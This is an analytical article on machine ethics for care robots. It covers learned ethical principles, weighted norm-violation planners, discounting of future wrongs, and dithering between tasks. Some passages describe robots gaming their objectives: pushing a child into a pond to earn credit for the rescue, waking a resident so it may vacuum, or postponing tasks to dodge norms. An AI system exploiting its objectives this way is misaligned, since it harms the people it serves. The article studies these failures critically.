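| A life-saving antibiotic, on long-standing religious grounds | Accept | −4 | −4 | 3 | $3a > 4h + 4b$ |
| Relief for the symptoms of a virus, because of false rumours | Accept | 0 | −2 | 2 | $a > b$ |
| Chemotherapy that would add a few months, because he has convinced himself that he has no cancer | Try again | 2 | 2 | −2 | $h + b > a$ |
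| Safe surgery on a disfiguring growth, apparently out of depression | Try again | 0 | 4 | −2 | $2b > a$ |

The chemotherapy case implies that $4h + 4b > 4a$. Together with the antibiotic case, this gives $3a > 4a$, which is possible only if $a$ is negative. But the virus and surgery cases give $a > b > a/2$, which is possible only if $a$ is positive. So no weights, positive or negative, reproduce all four verdicts.

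The proof applies only to these scores. MedEthEx learned a principle that covers all 18 cases the dilemma allows. Under this principle, the worker should try again if the decision is not fully autonomous and the patient faces any harm or a severe loss of benefit. A weighted sum can match the principle in all 18 cases with weights of 4 on harm, 2 on benefit and 3 on autonomy, if accepting a fully autonomous refusal scores 8 instead of 2. In the antibiotic case, autonomy then contributes 27 toward accepting the refusal, and the other two duties together contribute 24 toward trying again. The high score makes moral sense, because the ethicists regard such a refusal as final even if the patient will die.

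The better argument for clauses is that people can read them. An ethicist can trace each clause to the verdict behind it, but would find it harder to explain why the score should be 8 rather than 7, which would leave the antibiotic case tied. Clauses and weighted sums share a weakness. Both use only the differences between scores, so the principle has to rank charging the battery against fetching the book the same way whether or not a resident is unsteady on her feet.

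### EthEl and the Nao robot

Anderson and Anderson, in *Toward ethical intelligent autonomous healthcare agents*, imagine a day for their care robot, EthEl. Whenever its situation changes, the robot ranks its possible actions again and does the one that comes first. It charges its batteries, then goes round asking residents whether they need anything. When a resident in distress asks for a nurse, EthEl breaks off its rounds because preventing harm now overrides doing good. Later it reminds a man to take a medicine that would make him more comfortable, but he is in a conversation and wants to wait, so EthEl accepts the delay.

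EthEl fetches a book for another resident and then reminds the man again, because his doctor has said that he will soon be in a lot of pain without the medicine. He ignores the robot, so it goes to tell a nurse. By then its batteries are low, so it returns to its charger. EthEl's day is easier than the invented care robot's because its tasks mostly arrive one at a time and nobody is waiting for a promised book when a resident calls for help.

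The scenario includes no numbers, but the same paper gives a principle for one part of it, whether to notify an overseer that a patient has refused medication. Notifying is preferable if any of these conditions holds:

- harm ≥ 1;
- benefit ≥ 3;
- harm ≥ −1, benefit ≥ −3 and autonomy ≥ −1.

Suppose a refused painkiller would do the man a little good. Notifying scores 1 on benefit and −1 on autonomy, and keeping quiet scores −1 and 1. The differences are 2 and −2, which satisfy none of the conditions, so the robot keeps quiet. If the painkiller would do him a lot of good, the benefit scores become 2 and −2. The benefit difference is then 4, and the robot notifies the overseer.

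The Andersons tried this on Nao, a small humanoid robot from the French company Aldebaran Robotics. In Scientific American's *Robot Be Good*, they describe it as the first robot, to their knowledge, to rely on an ethical principle. A doctor or other overseer enters the time of the dose, the most harm that missing it could do, the most good that taking it could do, and how long each effect takes. The robot uses these figures to raise or lower its duty scores as time passes (Anderson and Anderson, 2015, *Toward Ensuring Ethical Behavior from Autonomous Systems*), so it might respect a refusal at ten o'clock but report the same refusal at noon.

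A later version has six actions and seven duties. In *Toward Ethical Autonomous Systems*, Anderson, Anderson and Berenz show this version's scores in one situation, in which the robot reminds the patient.

| Duty | Charge | Remind | Engage | Warn | Notify | Seek task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honour commitments | −1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Stay ready | 1 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Do good | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
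| Respect autonomy | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 | −2 | 0 |
| Prevent harm | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Avoid non-interaction | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Prevent immobility | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Three of the seven duties make no difference here. With equal weights, charging, reminding and seeking a task tie at −1. If honouring commitments has a weight of 2 and the other duties 1, reminding scores 0 and the other two actions score −2, so a weighted sum picks the same action as the robot. Surprisingly, reminding a patient to take his medicine counts against doing good, while seeking a task counts in favour of it. The designers evidently treat the reminder as a commitment the robot must honour.

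These scores come from a separate learning step. Liao, Anderson and Anderson (2018), in *Representation, Justification and Explanation in a Value Driven Agent*, list ten perceptions that can be true or false, such as "low battery", "refused medication" and "ignored warning". A decision tree, a branching series of yes-or-no questions, converts these perceptions into the table of scores. The project's ethicist supplied the examples used to train the tree, so much of the moral judgment is made before the robot applies any principle. The tree also cannot distinguish a firm refusal from a mild one, because "refused medication" can only be true or false.

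### Sorting with an intransitive principle

To choose among its six actions, the Nao robot sorts them, using the principle to compare two at a time. Sorting is reliable only if the comparisons are transitive. In 2006 Anderson and colleagues listed it as an open question whether the relationships between duties have this property. By 2014 Anderson and Anderson were saying that a principle can define a transitive relation, which divides the actions into groups from best to worst, with ties inside each group. The five-clause driving principle in that paper is a counterexample. Take three options that differ only on two duties:

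| | Lane | Preventing harm |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | −2 |
| B | 0 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 0 |

The principle is not transitive. It holds for A over B, because A is better on lane by 1, and for B over C, because B is better on harm by 1. It does not hold for A over C, because A is no better than C on lane and worse on harm by 2, which satisfies no clause. Between A and C, the principle holds only for C over A.

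The other two comparisons also hold in reverse, so A ties with B and B ties with C. A sort might compare neighbours and swap them only when the principle does not hold for the one in front. Such a sort would leave the list A, B, C unchanged, with A first, and would also leave C, B, A unchanged, with C first. A and C are the same except that A is worse at preventing harm, so the outcome should not depend on the list's starting order.

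The same thing happens to the care robot after a single verdict, when its one clause is Δharm ≥ −1. On harm, the nurse scores 2, the reminder 1 and the book 0, so the reminder ties with both the others, even though the nurse ranks above the book. If the list starts as book, reminder, nurse, the sort leaves the book first. No set of utilities could produce this pattern of ties, because equality between numbers is transitive.

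A designer can avoid the problem by having the robot compare every pair and discard any option that strictly loses to another. Among A, B and C, this removes A. Under the driving principle, at least one option always remains because the principle's strict preferences cannot form a cycle. The care robot would be left with the nurse and the reminder, and it would need more verdicts to choose between them.

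### The Ethical Turing Test

Anderson and Anderson checked their principles with what they call an Ethical Turing Test, after Alan Turing's test for machine intelligence. They gave five ethicists the same dilemmas as the system and counted how often the answers matched. The 28 multiple-choice questions covered medication reminders, reconsidering treatment, search and rescue, and assisted driving. The ethicists agreed with the system in 123 of their 140 answers, or 88%.

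One of the five was the project's own ethicist, who agreed with the system on every question. Without that person's answers, the agreement is 95 out of 112, or 85%. This is still high, since each dilemma offers two actions and guessing would match about half the time. The four outside ethicists disagreed with the system on three, three, four and seven questions, but a majority of the five agreed with it on each of the 28 questions.

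A more serious problem is that about 60% of the questions came from the cases on which GenEth had learned its principles. GenEth fits its training cases by design, so these questions test only whether other ethicists agree with the verdicts it was given. Their agreement matters because the method depends on consensus, but it doesn't show whether the principles work in new cases. Only about 11 questions could show that. The two new driving questions, about mild speeding and a hay bale without a vehicle close behind, were fairly similar to the training cases.

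Anderson and Anderson expect ethicists to agree more if the questions are reworded to point more clearly to the ethical features. They probably would, but the test would then measure less, because a robot must be able to recognise which duties a situation involves, and the new wording would point these out to the ethicists. The ethicists disagreed most about reconsidering treatment, where the worker must decide whether to accept a refusal. The Andersons hold that machines should not make decisions on which ethicists disagree, and they think a machine is less likely to work in this domain anyway.

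### Later systems

The Andersons went on to build a fuller care robot, and *A Value-Driven Eldercare Robot* (Anderson, Anderson and Berenz, 2018) reports versions in simulation and on a physical machine. Liao and colleagues worked on having such a robot justify its choices. They turn its perceptions, scores and clauses into arguments that can attack one another, and an action is justified if the argument for it survives the attacks on it. They also use this method to detect inconsistencies in what the robot takes to be true. The newest project listed on the Andersons' website, Machine Ethics, dates from 2022, and no care home appears to use a robot with a principle learned in this way.

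Other researchers have kept parts of the approach. *Logic Programming and Machine Ethics* (2020) also favours inductive logic programming, but combines it with non-monotonic logic, in which new information can overturn an earlier conclusion. This suits rules with exceptions, such as keeping a promise unless somebody needs help. *METHAD*, by Meier, Hein and colleagues, describes an algorithm from the Technical University of Munich that advises on moral dilemmas in medical institutions, as MedEthEx did for refusals of treatment.

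In *Estimating Weights of Reasons Using Metaheuristics*, Alcaraz, Knoks and Streit start from a philosophical theory in which the weights of reasons determine whether an action is required, forbidden or permissible. They estimate those weights with metaheuristics, which are general-purpose search methods. A designer who wants numbers for the care robot could likewise collect ethicists' verdicts on pairs of tasks and search for scores and weights that fit them.

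## Suspending a duty at a cost

The care robot's table does not include how long each task takes or what the robot should do next if the nurse is away from her station. Kasenberg and Scheutz designed the planner for their simulated vacuum cleaner to handle both problems. It plans many steps ahead, accounts for the chance that things go wrong, and lets the robot suspend any duty at a cost for each step of the suspension.

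### Planning when actions can fail

The planner represents the robot's world as a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, the actions available in each state, and the probability that an action leads to each possible next state. In one state, the care robot might be in the corridor with a half-full battery and a book to deliver while a resident is in distress. Going to the nurse's station might lead to a state in which the robot has found the nurse, with probability 0.9, or to one in which the station is empty, with probability 0.1. These probabilities depend only on the current state and action, so the state must include anything from the past that still matters.

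A policy is a plan that gives the robot an action for every situation it might reach. To find the best policy, the planner adds each action's immediate cost to the average cost of the states it may lead to, assuming the robot acts as well as possible from there. It repeats this calculation for all states until the costs stop changing.

If the robot runs forever, its costs may add up to infinity, and the planner cannot compare two infinite totals. Planners usually avoid this by discounting, which multiplies a cost $t$ steps ahead by $\gamma^t$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is below 1. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a cost of 1 at every step forever adds up to 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100.

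The planner also needs the norms in a form it can check. Kasenberg and Scheutz use linear temporal logic (LTL), which adds four operators to ordinary logic. X A means A is true at the next step, F A that it is true now or at some later step, and G A that it is true now and at every later step. A U B means A stays true until B becomes true. A promise to bring a book could be written as F *delivered*, but the robot would satisfy this even if it took a year. For a promise to bring it before four o'clock, the designer could write (not *four o'clock*) U *delivered*.

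The vacuum robot has four norms, each with a weight:

| Norm | In temporal logic | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Keep all rooms clean | G *rooms clean* | 1 |
| Do not interrupt people | G (*robot silent* U *person not talking*) | 5 |
| Do not get damaged | G not *robot damaged* | 200 |
| Do not injure people or allow their injury | G not *injured*, for each person | 40,000 |

### Keep or suspend

Earlier planners selected the policy most likely to satisfy all the norms. When norms conflict, that probability is zero for every policy, so these planners rate a robot that cleans most of the day no higher than one that never cleans.

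Kasenberg and Scheutz therefore let the robot decide at each step whether to keep or suspend each norm, in addition to choosing an ordinary action. Each norm has a small automaton whose state records what the norm still requires. If the robot keeps the norm, the automaton updates its state based on the current step. If the robot suspends the norm, the state stays the same, as though the step had not happened, and the planner counts the norm's weight as a penalty.

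Kasenberg and Scheutz (2018), in *Inverse Norm Conflict Resolution*, give a simpler description of the same idea. Take the record of everything that happened and strike out steps until the rest obeys the norm. The violation cost is the cheapest way of doing this. For several norms the total is

$$\text{Viol} = \sum_i w_i \sum_{t \in J_i} \gamma^t,$$

where $w_i$ is the weight of norm $i$ and $J_i$ is the set of steps struck out for it. If a room was dirty only at steps 3 and 4, the cleaning norm costs $\gamma^3 + \gamma^4$.

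The robot follows the policy with the lowest expected violation cost. After each step, it also chooses again which steps in its history to count as suspended, because an unlucky outcome can change which choice has the lowest cost.

*Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2023) calls this kind of planning minimum-violation synthesis, in which each rule has a penalty and the planner minimises the penalties. Several older planners also let a robot skip steps in return for a penalty, but only in finite plans where the result of each action was certain. Kasenberg and Scheutz extended the idea to actions with uncertain results and to plans without an end.

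### The vacuum robot's four scenarios

The simulated home has two rooms. The robot starts in Room 1 and a person starts in Room 2. At each step, the person changes rooms with probability 0.125 and, in the first three scenarios, makes a new mess with probability 0.2. The discount factor is 0.99.

The first scenario includes only the cleaning norm, which the robot cannot fully satisfy because new messes keep appearing and it has to recharge. It vacuums for as long as it can and then docks, because suspending the norm during a recharge loses less utility than letting the battery run out and suspending the norm forever.

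In the second scenario, a puddle in Room 1 would damage the robot, but it evaporates in three steps. The penalty for waiting is 1 + 0.99 + 0.9801 = 2.97, against 200 for damage, so the robot waits, and cleans Room 2 in the meantime if the person makes a mess there. The 200 covers only one step of damage. Vacuuming up the whole puddle would take three steps, with a total penalty of about 594, which favors waiting even more.

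The third scenario replaces the puddle with broken glass, which injures the person each time they enter Room 1. The robot cannot warn them. Ignoring the glass for one step carries a penalty of 1 for the dirty room and 0.125 × 40,000 = 5,000 for the risk of injury, or 5,001 in total. The penalty for vacuuming it up is only 200, so the robot does so despite the damage this causes.

In the fourth scenario the robot can warn the person, who may be on the phone. It takes one step to reach them, and with probability 0.8 they are still talking. If the robot warns them and then leaves the glass where it is forever, the cost is

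$$5 \times 0.99 \times 0.8 + \frac{1}{1-0.99} = 3.96 + 100 = 103.96.$$

This is less than the 200 for vacuuming, so the robot interrupts the call. Kasenberg and Scheutz give no cost for waiting until the call ends, which might seem more polite since the person stays in the same room while talking. But if the person could hang up and walk off within one step, the risk of waiting would far outweigh the interruption.

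### What the weights imply

The weights are also exchange rates, although Kasenberg and Scheutz do not discuss them in this way. One injury counts as much as 200 steps of damage, 8,000 interruptions or 40,000 steps with a dirty room. The robot would therefore accept any injury risk below 0.5% (200/40,000) to avoid one step of damage to itself. Many owners would find that risk too high for a vacuum cleaner. To avoid an interruption, the robot would accept an injury risk of up to 1 in 8,000.

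The scenarios hardly test these rates. If the robot ignored the glass for good, the person would walk into it repeatedly, with an expected loss of about 260,000. Vacuuming would still have the lower expected loss if the injury weight were only 16, so the robot's sensible behaviour around the glass is little evidence for a weight of 40,000.

The penalties also depend on what "damaged" means. In the printed figures, damage counts for only one step. But the robot cannot regain lost health, so a designer could reasonably count it as damaged from then on. With the same weights, one step of damage would then add a penalty of 200 at every later step, or 20,000 in all.

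### Discounting future wrongs

Discounting has the largest effect in the phone-call scenario. The interruption accounts for only 3.96 of the 103.96 penalty. The other 100 is the penalty for never cleaning Room 1 again, half the penalty for one step of damage.

The robot also never comes to prefer vacuuming up the glass. Delaying the damage by one step reduces its penalty by 2 (1% of 200), while leaving the room dirty for that step adds a penalty of only 1. The robot therefore gains by waiting at every step.

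A slightly higher discount factor reverses the decision. At 0.995, warning the person and leaving the glass has a total cost of 3.98 + 200 = 203.98, so vacuuming has the lower cost. At 0.999, the total for warning and leaving the glass rises to 1,004. The decision changes at about 0.9949, so whether the robot clears up the glass depends on the third decimal place of the discount factor, which Kasenberg and Scheutz introduced to keep the totals finite.

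The penalty for a future injury shrinks in the same way. If an injury is certain to happen in 528 steps, which is less than nine minutes at one step per second, its penalty is 40,000 × 0.99^528, or about 198. That is less than the penalty for one step of damage now, so if the robot could prevent the injury only by acting now, it would protect itself instead. Uncertainty about the future does not justify this discounting, because the probabilities in the MDP already account for it.

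Kasenberg and Scheutz themselves call it debatable whether a planner should discount future wrongs, and they consider two alternatives. The planner could stop counting wrongs after a fixed number of steps, but that is similarly short-sighted. It could instead minimise the average cost per step over an endless future, but then no temporary violation would matter, since a single injury averaged over infinitely many steps comes to zero. They suggest that a hybrid might work better.

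Other researchers have built discounting into temporal logic. In *Discounting in LTL* (2014), later events count less, at a rate set by a function that the designer chooses. *Policy Synthesis and Reinforcement Learning for Discounted LTL* (2023) allows a different discount factor for each temporal operator in a formula. A designer could therefore discount injuries more slowly than dirt. With a factor of 0.9999 for injuries, a guaranteed injury would count less than one step of damage now only if it were about 53,000 steps away, instead of 528. But with any factor below 1, an injury far enough in the future would still count less than the damage.

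### Duration and seriousness

Kasenberg and Scheutz also concede in *Inverse Norm Conflict Resolution* that their violation cost relies on an assumption that is probably false of real moral norms: that the badness of a violation depends mainly on how long it lasts. For example, a robot can reveal a resident's secret in one time step, which may be worse than blocking a corridor for sixty.

The assumption can also put the care robot's errands in the wrong order. Suppose the robot receives a penalty of 4, its harm weight, for every step that the resident stays in distress, and a penalty of 2, its promise weight, for every step that the woman has no book. Delivering the book takes 5 steps. If finding the nurse takes 3 steps, the total penalty is 4×3 + 2×8 = 28 for getting the nurse first and 2×5 + 4×8 = 42 for delivering the book first, so the robot gets the nurse first. If finding the nurse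 takes 12 steps, the totals are 4×12 + 2×17 = 82 and 2×5 + 4×17 = 78, so the robot delivers the book first. The resident then waits an extra 5 steps because the nurse is further away. Discounting at 0.99 changes neither decision. Doing the shorter job first is reasonable when the robot has two dirty rooms to clean, but not when the resident might be having a heart attack.

The planner in *Generating Explanations for Temporal Logic Planner Decisions* (Kasenberg, Thielstrom and Scheutz, 2020) drops both assumptions. It counts a norm as either satisfied or violated, however long the violation lasts, and adds up the results without discounting. It also lets the designer rank some norms strictly above others. In the paper's example, a robot shopping for its owner has one norm to leave the shop holding the goods and another not to leave with anything it has not bought. The robot buys the goods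 if it has enough money and otherwise leaves empty-handed.

If the cost of breaking a norm is all-or-nothing, breaking it again adds no cost, so a robot that has stolen a watch has no further reason not to steal the glasses. Kasenberg and colleagues avoid this by counting the norm separately for each object, which works for shoplifting. For damage or distress, the designer would have to decide what counts as one violation.

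Planners could also measure how badly a robot misses a requirement. *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) criticises LTL planners because their violation measures have to come from outside the logic. It proposes using a logic for continuous signals, with a measure that combines distance and time. A robot that passes ten centimetres too close to someone then scores better than one that passes fifty centimetres too close. This suits distances, but nobody has an equally natural measure for a broken promise.

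### The cost of adding norms

The calculation grows exponentially with the number of norms. Each norm can be kept or suspended, so four norms give 16 combinations for every ordinary action and twenty give more than a million. The number of states grows too, because the planner has to track every automaton at once. If each automaton has three states, four norms multiply the number of states by 81, and twenty by about 3.5 billion. The robot does most of this work once, before it starts to act, but Kasenberg and Scheutz say that even moderately large sets of norms quickly become intractable. They suggest using heuristics to pick out the norms likely to be relevant.

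Later work has reduced parts of the problem. The 2020 planner accepts only norms that can be judged from a finite history, which allows simpler automata, but its running time is still exponential in the number of norms. *Good-for-MDP State Reduction for Stochastic LTL Planning* (Weinhuber, De Giacomo and colleagues, 2025) shrinks the automaton that a planner builds from a formula. In general, the automaton's size can grow doubly exponentially with the length of the formula, but the paper gives a construction that grows only singly exponentially for requirements that the robot must meet repeatedly, such as returning to its charger. This would help with long, complicated norms, but a planner would still have to combine just as many automata. The method also maximizes the chance of meeting one goal, without suspensions.

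*A Simple Doxastic Deontic Logic for Norm-Guided Decision Making* (2026) uses logic to express the problem of choosing the decision with the least total violation weight. Under certain conditions, a program can quickly translate this problem into weighted partial MaxSAT, a standard problem in which some constraints are compulsory and the solver minimizes the total weight of the others it leaves unsatisfied. MaxSAT is hard in the worst case, but good solvers exist. The paper also distinguishes violations judged by the facts from violations judged by what the agent believes. If the care robot wrongly believes that a resident is asleep and leaves her in distress, it violates its duty judged by the facts, but perhaps not judged by its beliefs.

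### The child in the pond

Kasenberg and Scheutz's vacuum robot is penalized for violations but not rewarded for good deeds. Many designers instead give every state a positive or negative utility and have the robot maximize the total. Yun, Oren and Croitoru (2022), in *Utility Functions for Human/Robot Interaction*, imagine such a robot working as a nanny. A child in the water has a utility of −0.2, because the child might not drown, and a rescued child has a utility of 0.5. Leaving the child on the bank is worth 0. The robot therefore gains 0.3 by pushing the child in and then rescuing them, and 3 by doing so ten times.

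The care robot could find the same loophole. Suppose upsetting a resident scores −1 on preventing harm, or −4 after weighting. Finding a nurse for her afterwards scores 5, so the two together score 1. With no other tasks to do, the robot would raise its total by upsetting a resident and then finding her a nurse.

A designer might solve the pond problem by scoring a rescued child at 0 instead of 0.5, the same as a child who stayed dry, because the rescued child is no better off. A push and a rescue would then total −0.2, and the robot would still pull out a child who had fallen in, because each further step the child spent in the water would lower the total. Some other cases are harder to correct. Whether a robot owes a woman a book depends on whether it promised her one, but her present condition is the same either way. Kasenberg and Scheutz's automata handle this by storing the relevant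 history as part of the state.

Yun and colleagues score whole sequences of states instead, and try three functions:

- The mean averages the utilities of all the states.
- The blame function adds up the negative utilities, leaving out the starting state, and divides by the number of negative states in the whole sequence.
- The occurrence function does the same, but first divides each negative utility by the number of times that state has occurred so far.

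They want one rescue to score higher than a rescue, a push and a second rescue. If the child starts in the water, the mean gives 0.15 to both sequences, so it does not discourage the push. The blame function gives 0 and −0.1, and the occurrence function 0 and −0.05, so both discourage it. They then compare the functions on a list of desirable properties:

| Property | Mean | Blame | Occurrence |
|---|---|---|---|
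| Later states cannot make up for a loss | No | Yes | Yes |
| If adding states lowers the score, those states do not score above 0 alone | No | Yes | Yes |
| Repeating a sequence has less effect each time | No | No | Yes |
| States outside the sequence do not matter | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Successive gains get smaller | No | Yes | Yes |
| Successive losses get larger | No | No | No |
| A single state scores 0 | No | Yes | Yes |
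| A single state scores its own utility | Yes | No | No |

No function can have all eight properties unless every utility is 0, because the last two otherwise contradict each other. A designer probably should not want all eight anyway. For example, if repeating a sequence has less effect each time, a second push counts less than the first.

The first row of the table appears to be wrong for both blame and occurrence. Suppose that the robot starts in a harmless state, then does harm worth −0.9, and then harm worth −0.1. Both functions give −0.9 after the first harm and −1.0/2 = −0.5 after the second, so the robot improves its score by doing a little more harm. The same fault appears in the pond example if the child starts on the bank. With the counting that reproduces the paper's scores, one push gives −0.2 on both functions. Ten pushes still give −0.2 on blame but about −0.06 on occurrence,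 so a robot that keeps pushing gets a better occurrence score.

The fault comes from dividing by the number of bad states, which keeps every score between −1 and 1. A plain sum of the negative utilities, much like Kasenberg and Scheutz's violation cost, would count every push in full.

Even a plain sum would not measure blame. All three functions use only the utilities of the states, so a child who slips into the pond while the robot is across the garden counts against the robot as much as a child it pushed. Yun and colleagues observe that people expect someone who pushes a child into a pond to be blamed, and not to be rewarded for the rescue. They connect blame with causation, intention and the chance that the agent could have prevented the harm, but leave adding these to a utility function to later work. A designer would at least have to record what the robot did and compare the result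 with what would have happened otherwise.

Robots that learn by trial and error can find similar loopholes. Robohub's account of research at TU Wien describes agents that earned extra reward for complying with norms. In some scenarios, the agent either ignored the norms or learned to put off its task, whatever the size of the rewards. Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan (2024) therefore switched to penalising violations in *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts*. The penalties still needed tuning by trial and error, so in *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour* they made each norm a separate objective and had an algorithm select the weights.

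Penalties do not close every loophole either. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026) describes "norm avoidance", in which an agent games its norms much as other agents game their rewards. For example, a robot that may not vacuum while a resident is asleep could wake her and then vacuum without any penalty, unless its designer had also penalized waking her.

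## Switching tasks, ties and commitments

If the care robot ranked its tasks only once, it would keep delivering a book even after a resident collapsed in the corridor. The Andersons' EthEl avoids this by ranking its actions again whenever its situation changes. But when two tasks score nearly the same, a small change in the scores is enough to make the robot switch from one to the other.

Suppose the care robot is on its way to fetch the book, a task that scores 4, when it hears a resident who may be in distress. It judges her distress from her voice, and its estimate wavers between 1.5 and 2 on the harm scale. The nurse errand scores four times that estimate, minus 3, so its score moves between 3 and 5. The robot changes direction every time the estimate crosses 1.75, and it may reach neither the nurse nor the book.

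Roboticists call this dithering. *The Irrational Machine* (2025) describes a similar fault, "policy oscillation", in which a robot's priorities keep changing although nothing important has changed around it. Delay near a hazard can put people at risk. Some switching is sensible, however, and if the resident's distress really did rise and fall, the robot might be right to switch tasks.

The care robot tends to dither because its table leaves out travel, so an errand has the same score one step from the end as it had at the start. If the scores counted the time remaining, each step towards the book would raise that errand's score, and a few steps would usually break a near-tie. This would not help much if changes in the estimate kept shifting the nurse's total by two points.

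### Winfield's robot and the hole

The best-known example of a robot dithering over a moral choice comes from Alan Winfield, a roboticist at the University of the West of England in Bristol. *Towards an Ethical Robot* (Winfield, Blum and Liu, 2014) describes an experiment with e-pucks, which are small wheeled robots, in an arena of 2.2 by 1.8 metres with a virtual "hole" 60 centimetres square. One robot could detect the hole and had to get past it to reach a goal. Another, standing in for a person, could not detect the hole and drove straight towards it. The second robot avoided obstacles, so the first could save it by getting in its way.

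Every half second, a program called a consequence engine simulated about 30 places to which the first robot could move. It predicted what would happen to both robots over the next ten seconds. Winfield and colleagues illustrate the choice with four actions and a danger score from 0 (safe) to 10 (fatal):

| Robot's action | Danger to robot | Danger to person |
|---|---|---|
| Ahead and left | 0 | 10 |
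| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 |
| Ahead and right | 4 | 4 |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 |

The robot takes the action that is least dangerous for the person, and considers its own safety only when all actions are equally safe for the person. Here it moves ahead and to the right, accepting a slow collision. Adding the two columns gives the same answer, since this action has a total danger of 8 and the others have 10 or 20. *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (Dennis, Fisher and Winfield, 2015) reports that the physical robot actually used a weighted sum. It scored each action on progress to the goal, danger to itself, danger to others and closeness to them, and took the action with the highest total.

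With one stand-in the robot succeeded every time. Winfield's team then added a second, starting at the same distance from the hole, and ran the experiment 33 times. Winfield gives the results in Robohub's *Experiments designing an ethical robot* (2014):

| Stand-ins saved | Runs | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 3 | 9% |
| One | 16 | 48% |
| Neither | 14 | 42% |

In the 14 failures, the robot clearly had time to save one stand-in, but the videos showed it setting off towards one, detecting the other and changing direction. In one failed run, it had detected both dangers by 5.7 seconds, and by 10.5 seconds it had missed its chance. In a run with a single stand-in, the robot intercepted it only about 1.6 seconds after detecting the danger. The consequence engine starts afresh every half second with no memory of its last choice. This helps it correct errors in its predictions, but it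 also means that nothing commits the robot to finishing a rescue it has begun.

The robot saved 22 of 66 stand-ins in total. It would have saved at least 33 if it had always stayed with the one it noticed first and always had time to save one. Winfield and colleagues attributed even the 19 successful runs to noise, because the robots never started at exactly the same place and time, so the engine sometimes detected one danger before the other. With only 33 runs, the true rate of complete failure could be between about 27% and 59%, but the cause is fairly clear from the videos.

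Winfield and colleagues chose not to add a rule for breaking the tie because they thought such a rule should rest on ethical rather than engineering grounds. That is a good reason not to program a robot to prefer, say, the younger of two people, but it is weaker here because the two stand-ins were alike and hardly any ethicist would prefer a robot that saves neither.

### Margins, minimum times and coin tosses

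The simplest way to keep a robot from switching back and forth between tasks is to require a margin before it switches. In *Towards Exploiting Geometry and Time for Fast Off-Distribution Adaptation* (2021), a robot with several learned policies keeps its current one until another scores higher by at least a fixed amount, ε. Engineers call this hysteresis, and a thermostat uses it when it starts heating at 19 degrees and stops at 21. *Eureka* (2026) explains that a system that switches between two modes needs two thresholds because, with only one, small errors in its estimates can make it switch back and forth repeatedly.

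A margin would have helped Winfield's robot, but it works badly for the nurse and the book. The two errands take turns leading by a full point, so a margin below 1 does not stop the dithering. A margin above 1 stops it, but then a robot that has started on the book will never leave it for the nurse. The nurse errand can't total more than 5, because the resident's distress already has the highest score on the scale.

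The designer can avoid this by setting a different margin for switching in each direction. The robot could leave the book as soon as the nurse errand scores higher, but return to it only when the book leads by more than 2. When the estimate drops and the nurse errand's score falls to 3, the book leads by only 1, so the robot keeps going for the nurse. A false alarm then delays the book for longer, but that seems acceptable.

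A minimum time on each task also limits dithering. If the robot ranks its tasks every half second but must stay with each for five seconds, it can switch at most 12 times a minute instead of 120. Five seconds would probably have been enough for Winfield's robot to save one stand-in. But an errand in a care home takes minutes, and a minimum that long would also make the robot ignore a resident who fell just after it set out.

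Rohlfshagen and Bryson (2010), in *Improved Animal-Like Maintenance of Homeostatic Goals via Flexible Latching*, measured this trade-off in simulated agents that had to eat and drink to survive and could otherwise groom or explore. Without persistence, an agent started eating when its energy fell below 200 and stopped as soon as it was back at 200. It soon needed food or drink again, so over 5,000 time steps it never groomed or explored. With a "latch", the agent kept eating until its energy reached 300, and it spent 468 steps grooming and 2,037 exploring.

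A strict latch worked poorly when something interrupted the agent, for instance when its food ran out. The agent would look for more food even if it was nearly full. A flexible latch let it reconsider its priorities at each interruption:

| Interruptions per need | Useful steps, strict latch | Useful steps, flexible latch |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,627 | 3,195 |
| 3 | 1,493 | 2,906 |
| 5 | 1,028 | 2,666 |

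Here "useful" means time spent eating, drinking, grooming or exploring, as opposed to travelling. The care robot could use the same idea by staying with a task unless something specific happens, such as a call for help or a blocked corridor. This is better than a fixed minimum time because the robot can respond to an emergency without waiting. But someone has to list the events that should make the robot switch, and a resident who suffers quietly may not trigger any of them.

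Persisting with a task can also cause problems. Girard, Cuzin and colleagues (2003), in *A basal ganglia inspired model of action selection*, compared two ways of controlling a Lego robot that had to "feed" on dark tiles and "digest" on light ones. One always chose the action with the highest score, while the other, modelled on part of the vertebrate brain, added a bonus to the action in progress. When the team added a grooming action, the first version switched back and forth between grooming and feeding, while the second finished its meal. Both versions lasted more than an hour in every run of the survival tests, so frequent switching need not be disastrous. Girard and colleagues warn that the bonus can also trap a robot in an action that no longer helps it. They add that an animal feeding in a dangerous place should keep stopping to look for predators. A care robot has a similar reason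 to keep listening while it carries out a task.

The designer could also penalize the robot each time it switches tasks. *TARC* (2025) tests a related penalty in low-level motion control, applying it each time a four-legged robot makes a new decision. Penalties up to 0.001 had no effect. Between 0.001 and 0.005, the robot made far fewer decisions without performing worse, and at 0.05 or more its performance collapsed. The effects may differ for moral tasks, but setting such a penalty without testing it on the robot would be rash.

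The best time to switch may be at the end of a subtask. According to *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning as a Model of Human Task Interleaving* (2020), people tend to do this because switching is easier then. The care robot would therefore consider recharging after it has handed over the book rather than halfway down the corridor.

If two tasks are exactly tied, the robot can choose at random, but it has to remember the result. A robot that tossed a new coin every half second would dither as badly as Winfield's. Random choice also gives two people in equal danger an equal chance of rescue, which a fixed rule may not. Dennis and colleagues rebuilt the experiment on a small simulated grid, where the robot's first move always took it to the same corner. As a result, one person never fell into the hole, while the other fell in with a probability of 71.9%. They note that picking at random among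 equally good squares would have changed this. However, random choice can produce different actions in the same situation, which makes a robot harder to test and its choices harder to explain to a family.

### A promise to rescue one victim

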